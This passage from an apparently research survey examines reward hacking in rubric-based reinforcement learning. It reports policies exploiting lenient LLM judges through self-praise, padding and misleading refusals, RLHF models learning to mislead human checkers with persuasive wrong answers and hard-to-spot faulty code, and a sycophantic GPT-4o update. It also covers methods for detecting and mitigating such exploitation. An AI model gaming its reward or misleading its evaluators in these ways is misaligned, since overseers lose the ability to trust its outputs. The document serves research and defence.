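|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |
| Majority vote of the three | 69.2% | 0.30 |

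These percentages are less impressive than they look. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of their comparisons, so a program that always picked that plan without reading either one would have agreed with 70.0% of the individual choices. Cohen's κ corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

Chance agreement is how often two raters would match if each chose each model as often as they actually did, but spread those choices across the pairs at random. The reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, whose actual agreement covered 44% of the distance from there to 100%. Gemini's actual agreement was almost the same, but its chance agreement was about 64%, so its κ was much lower. On which plan better addressed the requirements, Claude agreed with the experts 78.0% of the time, but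 its κ was slightly below zero, which means it agreed with them slightly less often than chance would predict.

The three-judge vote matched the experts less often than the best single judge did. Claude was right only about half the time, so when the other two judges disagreed, its vote decided the outcome essentially at random. If the three judges' errors were independent, the vote would have matched the experts about 74.6% of the time, the average of the two better judges. The actual figure is lower, as would be expected if the judges' errors overlapped.

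With only 100 goals, each of these percentages has a margin of error of about 9 or 10 points, so the gap between the vote and GPT-5-Thinking could be due to chance. Still, these results are not evidence for the common assumption that a mixed panel will be closer to people than its best member. In practice, though, nobody knows which member is best until people have labelled some responses.

The experts didn't often agree with one another either. All three preferred the trained plan for 31 goals and the original for 2, with no unanimous preference on the other 67. If each expert had independently picked the trained plan 70% of the time, we would expect all three to prefer the trained plan for about 34 goals and the original for about 3. GPT-5-Thinking's κ suggests that the experts' choices weren't that random, since no judge can predict random choices better than chance. Still, part of what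 counts as judge error here is probably disagreement that a fourth expert would also have shown.

A judge's average over many goals is more dependable than its verdict on a single goal. Across all the machine-learning goals, all three judges preferred the trained model overall, as the experts did. In the two fields where no expert checked the plans, the judges disagreed.

| Trained for | GPT-5-Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
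|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 62.2% | 80.0% | 51.8% |
| Recent preprints in eight subjects | 55.9% | 64.8% | 29.3% |
| Medicine | 60.7% | 69.1% | 28.5% |

Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's plan. In medicine, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini favoured the plans written after training, while Claude clearly favoured the earlier ones. The experts' choices in machine learning make GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini more credible, but those choices are weak evidence about medicine. The average rubric score from the same three models rose in all three fields.

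### Judges that are stricter than people

Goel and colleagues also had experts and judges mark whether each criterion was met. The judges agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "unmet" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "met" marks.

Some of the disagreement comes from the grading rules, since the experts tended to give credit for anything the plan addressed, even imperfectly, while the judges withheld it if that part of the plan broke any of the seven guidelines. The disagreement still affects how we read the exploitation rate, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject. Mahmoud and colleagues cite their panel's agreement with experts to support treating that rate as a lower bound on what people would call hacking. Macro-F1 can't establish this, because it doesn't show whether the panel's errors are mostly too strict or too lenient. If reference judges tend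 to reject criteria that experts would accept, the true rate could be lower than the reported one.

Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion offers some protection against overly strict judging, and their grading instructions were simpler than the seven guidelines. Overly strict judging would also distort the rise in the rate during training less than the rate itself, because constant strictness would affect every checkpoint.

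### A free verdict misses what isn't there

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, found a serious weakness in replacing incomplete rubrics with a judge's overall opinion. They built 12 synthetic cloud-computing environments, each with two planted security problems, and prepared reports that were either correct or had exactly one flaw. A judge saw a full inventory of the environment and decided whether each report passed.

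Twelve of the reports left out one of the planted problems. When asked for a free verdict, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all twelve, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed ten and Claude Opus 5.5 passed nine. All three judges had the inventory, but their instructions didn't include checking whether the report was complete. When given six hand-written questions per environment, Sonnet caught every flaw in the set and still passed about 96% of the correct reports.

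The questions had the opposite weakness, because their author had written them for the planted flaws. When Asgari and colleagues added a real security problem that the author hadn't planned for, the judge using the hand-written rubric caught none of the reports that omitted it. With a different rubric, which included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory, the judge caught all of them. So the judge could find missing content when a question covered it.

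The evidence for using a checklist was weaker on two datasets with human labels. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries based on given passages, and annotators marked unsupported claims. SummEdits contains summaries labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. The table shows the shares of good texts that Sonnet passed and flawed texts that it caught.

| Instructions | RAGTruth, good texts passed | RAGTruth, flawed texts caught | SummEdits, good texts passed | SummEdits, flawed texts caught |
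|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free verdict | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 checks | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 checks | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 checks | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

On average across the two rates, the free verdict matched the human labels 84% of the time on both datasets. Ten checks matched them 68% of the time on RAGTruth and 80% on SummEdits. One of the RAGTruth checks allowed no inference beyond what the source directly supports, and more than half of the faithful answers to questions failed it. The annotators had accepted such inferences because answering a question from several passages usually requires some.

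A text in these experiments had to satisfy every check to pass, so small errors add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good texts, independently of one another, only about 60% of good texts pass. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as a paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75.0% of the faithful RAGTruth texts. A training reward that sums points across criteria would be less harsh, so these pass rates don't carry over to rubric training. The judges were also all Claude models.

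The two kinds of judging seem to be good at different things. A free verdict caught most unsupported claims, which are visible on the page, but a judge tends to overlook a missing finding unless a question directs it to look for one. This makes the rubric-free medical panel more believable on false claims and padding than on completeness. It did have a completeness question, so it was less likely to miss omissions than a free verdict, but it had to work out for itself what a complete answer would contain.

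### Does rewording a rubric bring judges closer to people?

Developers often have a model review a rubric for gaps and ambiguity. Asgari and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review the hand-written security rubrics this way for four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. Opus had added requirements that were not part of the task, most often that a report should recommend fixes.

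Using a small number of human labels worked much better. On RAGTruth, Opus revised the ten checks after seeing 48 labelled texts, and the share of faithful texts that passed in a separate set rose from 42.9% to 71.4%, while the share of flawed texts caught hardly changed. One round of self-review without labels then cut the pass rate for faithful texts to 46.4%, because Opus removed exceptions for minor errors that it had added after seeing the labels.

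Han and Kim assumed that judges disagree where a rubric is unclear. They found the clauses on which their five judges disagreed most and had a model rewrite only those, without giving it any human labels. As a control, they also had it rewrite an equal number of randomly chosen clauses from the rest of the rubric.

On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, Krippendorff's alpha between the judges, where 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The control hardly changed it. But the judges' agreement with the experts on how to rank the summaries did not improve, changing by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of chat responses, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standards Han and Kim had set in advance. They had edited only 5 of the 34 HealthBench criteria, so that test was weak.

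Judges can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. Suppose a criterion has two possible readings, and two of four judges use the one the experts had in mind. On responses where the two readings lead to different verdicts, half of the judges' verdicts match the experts'. If an editor then rewrites the criterion so that only one reading is possible, all four judges will agree. But if the editor did not know the experts' reading and picked one at random, there is a 50% chance that all the verdicts on those responses match the experts' and a 50% chance that none do, so the expected match is still 50%.

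Some criteria have a wording problem unrelated to what experts value. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a response does *not* ask the user follow-up questions. In a preliminary test, Han and Kim gave the judges an invented response made up entirely of follow-up questions, and two judges marked the criterion as met. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then gave the opposite verdict. Rephrasing such a criterion should help, because everybody agrees on the right answer.

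Testing a revised rubric on a benchmark may not reveal that it has made judges less accurate elsewhere. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports rubric edits that preserved judges' benchmark performance but reduced their accuracy in the domain of interest by up to 27.9%. Policies trained on those judges' preferences picked up the same bias. Developers evidently need to recheck a validated rubric wherever they intend to use it, including on responses from the policy they are training.

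Agreement between judges is an attractive test because it doesn't require expert grades. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it to screen judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two models that run on local hardware agreed with two commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. No dental hygiene expert had graded the answers, though, and DeShong and colleagues note that judges can agree and still be inaccurate. They use the test only to decide which judges an expert should spend time checking, and it doesn't seem able to support much more than that.

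### Human approval is a proxy too

Human evaluators are the best check available on a judge, but their approval isn't the goal either. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts predicted which research plan would lead to better research, but nobody carried out the plans they preferred. Their predictions could be wrong in ways that a trained policy might learn to exploit.

This has happened with older models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long passages, for which the researchers knew the correct answers.

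After training, people approved of more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models had learned to argue more persuasively for wrong answers and to write faulty programs whose errors were harder to spot. No developer had asked for this, but the models were rewarded for evaluators' approval and learned to win it, just as a policy learns to satisfy a lenient judge.

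The experts who compared research plans had 45 minutes for each comparison, which must have made them harder to mislead. Few developers can pay experts for that much time, and their large-scale ratings usually come from people who spend a few seconds on each response.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off.

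The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger. OpenAI concluded that the new reward had helped weaken the main reward signal, which had been limiting this tendency, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. None of its routine evaluations before launch measured sycophancy, so the testers' unease was its only warning. OpenAI followed the users' ratings, released the update in late April 2025, and began withdrawing it within days.

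## Can the divergence be detected while training is running?

Developers can't detect the divergence from the training reward alone, because training raises the reward whether or not the responses improve. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the reward peaked at the last checkpoint or one evaluation earlier, although both policies trained with the weak judge had stopped improving well before then. Detecting the divergence requires a measurement that the reward doesn't include.

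### Stopping when a second score falls

The most obvious way to look for divergence during training is to have a stronger judge score responses to held-out prompts, as Yang and colleagues did for their *Rubric Dropout* runs. Measuring the exploitation rate, which is the share of new credit that a whole panel rejects, requires three such judges, and Mahmoud and colleagues call this expensive. With 300 prompts, it takes 900 calls to frontier models per checkpoint, or about 17,000 over a run. Each of these calls costs much more than a call to the training judge, but the same run makes about a million training-judge calls, so the added cost isn't obviously prohibitive.

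A developer also needs a rule for when to act on the second score. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run after the score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. On the HealthBench scores tabulated earlier for the medical runs, this rule would have stopped the weak-judge run at step 350 and kept the checkpoint from step 200. It would have let the strong-judge run finish, because its score fell only once, at the end.

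They tested the rule on simulated training curves. In 60% of the reinforcement-learning runs, the held-out score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then declined, while in the rest it kept rising. The rule stopped 99.3% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the runs that kept rising. A rule based on a plateau in the training loss stopped 38.3% of the declining runs and 24.7% of the others. Evaluating every 5% of the run saved 24% of the planned computing time, but evaluating every 30% saved less than 1%, because most of the run was over before the score could fall twice.

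These figures illustrate the rule but don't show how well it works on real runs, because the simulation assumes that hacking lowers the held-out score. Noise is also a problem. If a score has levelled off and varies only by random error, any three successive measurements have a one in six chance of being in decreasing order. Stopping a run on a plateau does little harm, but stopping one that is still improving slowly could do more.

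The rule also works only if the second judge recognises bad responses. Liu and colleagues' Llama policy wrote misleading refusals, but its scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose, so a rule based on that judge would not have stopped the training.

### Adding a known bias to the judge

In an ordinary run, nobody knows when exploitation began, so there is nothing to check a detector against. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* presents CHERRL, a training environment in which researchers deliberately add a known bias to the reward:

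$$\text{training reward}=\text{clean score}+0.5\,b$$

The clean score is an ordinary judge's rubric score between 0 and 1. A second judge checks only for the favoured feature and sets $b$ to 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. Suppose a good answer has a clean score of 0.9, and a mediocre one has a clean score of 0.6 but ends with the favoured phrase. The bonus adds 0.5 to the mediocre answer's score, so it receives the higher reward, 1.1. The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see how much of the reward comes from the bonus.

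The experiments tested four kinds of bias on two datasets, VerInstruct (instructions with checkable requirements) and HealthBench. The biases favoured particular words, a tone with warm closing phrases, self-praise, or a rigid format such as a fixed three-part structure. The favoured words on VerInstruct included "empower", and the favoured phrase on HealthBench was a closing "feel free" to ask more. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO, and both judges were copies of Qwen3.5-27B.

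### Dating the onset

To determine when exploitation began, the researchers tracked two quantities, each smoothed over five steps. The first is the average difference between the training reward and the clean score, which equals half the share of responses that earn the bonus. The second is the share of high-scoring responses (training reward of at least 0.99) in which a text search finds the feature. Exploitation begins at the first step where both quantities reach their thresholds.

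Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers used three for the average difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the high scorers (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). That makes 12 combinations, each of which gives a date. The most common date becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range. For example, if 22% of all responses earn the bonus, making the average difference 0.11, and 27% of the high scorers show the feature, the step satisfies six of the 12 combinations.

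This rule identifies when a shortcut spreads, even if the clean score doesn't fall. It also finds the feature more easily among high scorers than among responses in general, because a response with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as a high scorer, while a response without it needs a nearly perfect clean score.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs.

| Dataset | Favoured feature | Onset (range) | Benchmark score after training |
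|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | not reported |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | not reported |

The VerInstruct policies were evaluated on IFBench, a test of instruction following. The starting model scored 31.7, and a policy trained without any added bias scored 33.3. On HealthBench, the corresponding scores were 42.8 and 47.4. All six biased policies scored lower than the policy trained without added bias on the same benchmark. Four also scored below the starting model, while the two HealthBench policies trained to favour certain words or a certain tone scored slightly above it.

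The self-praise biases took longest to spread but did the most damage on both datasets, so a bias that appears late isn't necessarily mild. The general benchmarks were less sensitive. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias, so a developer who monitored only that benchmark would have preferred the self-praising policy. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge also rewards some of these patterns.

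### Why some biases appear sooner

The CHERRL researchers think a policy finds a bias sooner if the favoured feature tends to appear in good answers early in training. They measured this association with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets. The ratio is the odds that a good response (with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor response has it. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both. If 10% of good responses and 17.3% of poor ones praised themselves, the odds would be 0.111 and 0.209, and the ratio would be 0.53.

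Features with lower ratios had later onsets on both datasets. On VerInstruct, the ratio was 1.09 for words (onset at step 116), 0.86 for format (step 301) and 0.53 for self-praise (step 478). On HealthBench, it was 1.02 for tone (step 68), 0.91 for words (step 91) and 0.57 for self-praise (step 460). A plausible explanation is that training makes a feature more common if it appears mostly in good answers, even before the bonus has much effect. If a feature appears mostly in poor answers, the bonus first has to outweigh the pressure against those answers.

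The order matches the prediction in each dataset, which would happen by chance one time in 36. But self-praise comes last in both, so these aren't six independent tests. The researchers also repeated two of the runs with smaller and larger bonuses, but those results fit the explanation less well than they claim.

| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: odds ratio | Onset | Words on HealthBench: odds ratio | Onset |
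|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 316 | 0.79 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 301 | 0.91 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 262 | 0.87 | 70 |

The researchers write that lower odds ratios go with later onsets at every bonus size. Yet with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0, the favoured words have the lower ratio and the much earlier onset. When the researchers calculated the ratio over only the first 30 steps, this was true at all three bonus sizes. This comparison is across datasets, so the pattern may still hold within each one, but the odds ratio doesn't reliably predict which bias will appear first.

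How often the policy already writes the feature could matter more. The two factors in Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure are this frequency and the judge's acceptance rate. In CHERRL, the biased judge is meant to reward the feature wherever it appears, so frequency is the main difference between biases. The researchers suggest that the two runs showed no exploitation because warm closings are rare in VerInstruct answers and rigid formats are rare in medical ones.

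The researchers also found that, after the onset, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs. The exception was format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whatever the bonus. When they asked the untrained policy to produce each pattern, it managed the favoured words in all 300 trials, tone in 98.7%, self-praise in 95%, and the format in only 66%. A pattern that is hard to produce seems to spread slowly, which gives a developer more time to notice it, but the format was the only hard pattern tested.

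This evidence is limited to six runs, and each policy's onset comes from a single training run. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found in coding experiments that the onset varies substantially between repeated runs, so the difference between steps 68 and 91 may be random variation. The policy and both judges are also all Qwen models. A fixed bonus of 0.5 is a much simpler target than a real judge's errors, which vary between criteria.

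### Letting an agent read the logs

A developer usually has a record of the prompts, responses and scores from every step. CHERRL describes an agent designed to find when the divergence began from such logs. The agent can also read the rubrics, but not the clean score, the bonus or the description of the bias. It compares responses from early and late in training, guesses at a shortcut, and writes small programs to count how often it appears. It then narrows down the range of steps in which the shortcut became common.

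The table compares the best version of this agent, which uses Qwen3.5-plus, with a fixed monitor and with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running a Claude Opus model. The fixed monitor also uses Qwen3.5-plus and checks three responses, with their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Run | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
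| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |

The log-reading agent's estimated onsets were off by a total of 120 steps across six runs. The slow-spreading format accounted for 82 of those steps, though its estimated onset still fell within the reference range. The average error on the other five runs was under eight steps. Claude Code was off by a total of 274 steps with Opus and 198 with the same Qwen model as the log-reading agent, so the agent's specialised procedure probably helped. The fixed monitor still missed the same three onsets when it was given the scores as well as the responses. A phrase like "feel free to ask" looks harmless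 in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most of them.

The agent costs about five cents per run, which is cheap enough for routine use. But the experiment tested how well it could identify when exploitation began after training had finished, which is easier than detecting exploitation during training. The agent had the complete log, in which the shortcut was obvious by the end, and traced it back to its start. To raise an alarm at step 100, it would have to spot the shortcut without any later responses for comparison.

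The evaluation also included only the six runs where exploitation occurred, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which a developer would need before letting an agent stop an expensive run. And even when the agent dated the exploitation accurately, it didn't always explain it correctly. A version based on a different Qwen model dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but described it as a formatting template. Removing formatting from the reward would not have stopped the self-praise.

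The researchers acknowledge that all of the added biases leave visible patterns in the text. An agent that counts phrases would find it harder to flag responses that each contain a different false claim or that leave out an important warning.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. It compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it. During training, the policy is given only the prompt. As it learns to meet the criteria, responses it would once have written only when given the rubric should become likely without it.

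At each checkpoint, the policy receives the rubric in its instructions and writes 10 responses to each of 300 prompts. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds each response, once with the rubric and once without. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ the number of responses to each, and $o_{ij}$ the $j$-th response to prompt $i$. The two $\ell$ terms are the response's average log-probability per token without the rubric (prompt) and with it (cond). On average, $\Delta$ is at most zero, because the responses come from the policy with the rubric. The closer $\Delta$ gets to zero, the more the policy writes as if it had the rubric.

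Suppose the typical token in these responses has a probability of 0.50 when the policy sees the rubric, and that this stays the same throughout training.

| Stage of training | Probability without the rubric | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.40 | ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22 |
| Middle | 0.46 | ln 0.46 − ln 0.50 = −0.08 |
| Late | 0.44 | ln 0.44 − ln 0.50 = −0.13 |

The policy learns to follow the rubric between the early and middle stages, then moves away from it again. A developer watching $\Delta$ would prefer the middle checkpoint, even if the training score was highest at the end.

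The measure behaved much like this in the four main runs. Under the weak judge, $\Delta$ peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell, while under the strong judge it kept rising to the end. Within each run, its correlation with the reference panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Part of this correlation is expected, because both quantities rise for most of a run. The timing of the peaks is better evidence, and in every run $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score.

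Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the panel's score a developer would lose by picking the checkpoint with the highest $\Delta$ instead of the one the panel scored highest. In the medical runs with the weak judge, for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, picking by $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13%, while picking by the training score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. These are probably percentage points, since the smallest policy's panel score fell from 0.379 to 0.360 late in training, which is 1.9 points but 5% in relative terms. Either way, the choice of checkpoint made only a small difference. The measure may be more useful for recognizing when further training is wasted.

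These losses are also calculated as if the developer could choose from the whole run. During training, a developer can recognise a peak only after later values are lower, so they would still need something like the two-falls rule and would have to run a few extra evaluations.

The measure could mislead if the policy got worse at using the rubric, because responses written with and without it would then converge without any improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the weak-judge runs by having the panel score responses written with the rubric. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above the policies' best scores without it. Response length doesn't seem to explain the results either, since length grew most in the runs where $\Delta$ stalled.

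Its main limitation is that it treats rubric-following answers as the goal. In the medical run with the strong judge, $\Delta$ and the policy's success in meeting the rubric both rose until the last checkpoint. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it usually preferred the starting model. If seeing a rubric leads a policy to write a long answer that covers every criterion and includes a few false claims, $\Delta$ improves as the policy learns to write that answer unprompted. The measure can therefore detect drift from the rubric caused by a lenient judge, but not harm caused by something the rubric leaves out.

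### The correlation between proxy and true reward

In *Better Call Reward*, a paper on legal reasoning, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tracked the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward over the 128 most recent responses. They call this the Goodhart divergence metric, and they expect it to be close to 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards zero or below when training exploits the proxy.

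One experiment used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on yes/no legal questions, with a proxy reward for citations, legal jargon and length. It involved no judge or rubric. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. During training, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. Accuracy on 320 separate questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

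The correlation stayed near zero during training and ended at −0.020. With 128 responses, chance alone moves a correlation by about 0.09, so the final value is indistinguishable from zero. This correctly shows that the proxy was unrelated to correctness. But because that was true from the start, the experiment can't show whether a falling correlation would reveal when a good proxy starts to fail.

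The accuracy collapse is hard to interpret. The policy had to put its answer on the last line, and responses were limited to 256 tokens. By the end of training, most responses reached that limit, so accuracy may have fallen because answers were cut off, not because the policy learned to avoid giving them. Sahoo and Shenk used only one random seed and left testing a higher limit to future work.

A correlation also misses some divergence that matters. If a policy learns a phrase that earns every response an extra 0.2 points, the proxy scores rise relative to the true scores, but the correlation stays at 1. The correlation can also fall for a harmless reason, because true quality varies little once nearly all responses are good. The 128 responses here cover 16 prompts, so differences between prompts can distort the correlation, as they did for Landesberg's judge.

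Sahoo and Shenk's "regret gap" measures the drift directly by subtracting a rescaled gain in true reward from the gain in proxy reward. It rose to about 1.1. They set the scale by assuming that the two rewards move together during the first tenth of training. But within that tenth of their run, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50.0% at step 15 to 33.3% at step 45.

Either measure requires the true reward, and a developer who had it for every response would train on it instead. For open-ended tasks, the developer would have to use a reference judge's scores on a sample of responses. That judge needs to be independent of what the policy is learning to exploit. Sahoo and Shenk designed another score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly, but it depended almost entirely on length, which the proxy also rewarded. The score rose close to its maximum of 1 for nearly every response,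 so it stopped being informative.

### Signs before the behaviour becomes common

Some researchers look for signs of reward hacking inside the policy before its responses change much. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models with tests that faulty programs could pass. They probed how well the models could predict what the tests would accept and where that differed from correct code. This ability predicted later hacking while visible hacking was still rare. It persisted when a correct reward suppressed the hacking, so responses without hacking don't prove that the policy has lost the ability to exploit its reward.

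*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that a policy's internal activations can often reveal reward hacking while its text still looks harmless. The paper recommends activation monitoring as a supplement to a judge. Such monitoring requires access to the model's internals, which a developer training its own policy has. It isn't clear that it would work for rubric rewards, where the exploit may be just a vague sentence that a lenient judge accepts.

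Developers could use a forecast of when hacking will start to decide when to evaluate more often. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few smaller coding runs and predicts the onset of hacking under a different training set-up. Its median predictions were off by 11.3%. They found that the initial rate of hacking wasn't enough to predict the onset.

Lyu and colleagues also predicted when their maths policies would begin to exploit a judge. A policy had typically received several hundred rewards for an exploit before the exploit's rate rose by 5 percentage points. Someone who reads the high-scoring responses in the logs can therefore find the exploit before it shows up in the averages.

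A developer who finds one exploit also has to keep looking for others. Lyu and colleagues gave the policy two tricks. In four runs, the trick it wrote more often spread first, but in three of those the other trick had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second trick more often, so it could still spread after the first had become common. Counting only the first trick would have made the problem seem to be going away.

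## Which changes to the reward reduce the divergence?

When a policy exploits its reward, developers can change the reward and train again. Researchers have rewritten criteria, penalised unnecessary text, changed how they combine the judge's verdicts, and left out criteria at random. Most of these changes reduce the decline in quality but don't prevent it. The most promising is a reward that penalises unnecessary and false sentences, because a judge without the rubric preferred the resulting policy to its starting model. But language models judged nearly all the open-ended answers in these tests, and the same policy can appear to succeed or fail depending on the judge's instructions.

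### Criteria against known tricks

The simplest change is to add a criterion that penalises the behaviour exploiting the reward. *AdvancedIF* (2026), a paper on instruction following, adds a fixed set of negative criteria for known failures. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes criteria that penalise opening with praise for the user's question and closing with praise for the answer itself, two habits that received suspiciously high scores in early runs.

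These criteria only cover tricks that somebody has noticed, and a policy can switch to another trick, as Lyu and colleagues' maths policies did. A general criterion might cover tricks that nobody has noticed yet. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding two criteria to every medical rubric, requiring every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. GPT-5.4, judging without the rubric, preferred the resulting policy to its starting model in only 4.3% of comparisons, compared with 3.1% for a policy trained without the two criteria.

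Two general criteria are probably too few to matter among the two dozen or more in a typical medical rubric. They are also very strict. If every sampled response contains some padding, all of them fail the first criterion, which then gives GRPO no difference to reward.

Heavier penalties didn't help much either. When Ryu and colleagues had a model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria, the policy won 8.5% of comparisons, although the result could depend on how far the weights rose. Mahmoud and colleagues left a similar experiment to future work. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a similar failure after researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalised needless tests. The policy scored 25.3 on the physicians' agreed criteria, compared with 26.0 before the change.

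### Criteria that change during training

Rezaei and colleagues' method adds criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. *DR Tulu* also adds criteria during training, to reward useful content found in searches and penalize undesirable patterns in the policy's recent responses.

Ryu and colleagues trained a medical policy with their own version of Rezaei and colleagues' method. It had the highest rubric score of the policies they compared, but it won only 10.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the starting model. Its answers were 3.6 times as long as the starting model's. Adding criteria can evidently make a rubric more complete without making the policy's answers more concise.

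*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises criteria for a different reason. Vague wording makes it easy for a judge to credit something that isn't in the response. In one example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

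Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses from training, each credited with meeting a criterion, and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts depended very little on it.

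In MetaRubric, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so scores of 0.9, 0 and 1 earn nothing. Between stages of training, the method also rewrites vague criteria and gives more weight to the kinds of criterion the policy keeps failing. It accepts a rewrite only if the underlying requirement stays the same and the judge then agrees better with reference verdicts on separate cases. If the requirement could change, the rubric could drift towards whatever the policy already writes.

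Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than with a fixed judge and rubric. The questions have known answers, so a policy can't earn that gain by fooling a judge. But the training reward also included a quiz, in which a small model answered multiple-choice questions using only the policy's response. The quiz directly rewards responses that contain specific facts, so the total gain doesn't show how much the revised criteria or the three scores contributed.

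### Attacking the rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's weaknesses before a policy has a chance to find them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have one model attack a rubric and another repair it:

1. The attacker writes a response that should meet every criterion but has a serious flaw.
2. A judge checks that the response really earns full marks, and a second judge, acting independently, confirms the flaw.
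3. The repairer revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria survive.
4. The attacker starts again on the revised rubric, for up to seven rounds.

In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, so the repair adds a criterion for the location. The new criterion catches this error but not the countless other false claims a response could make about Paris.

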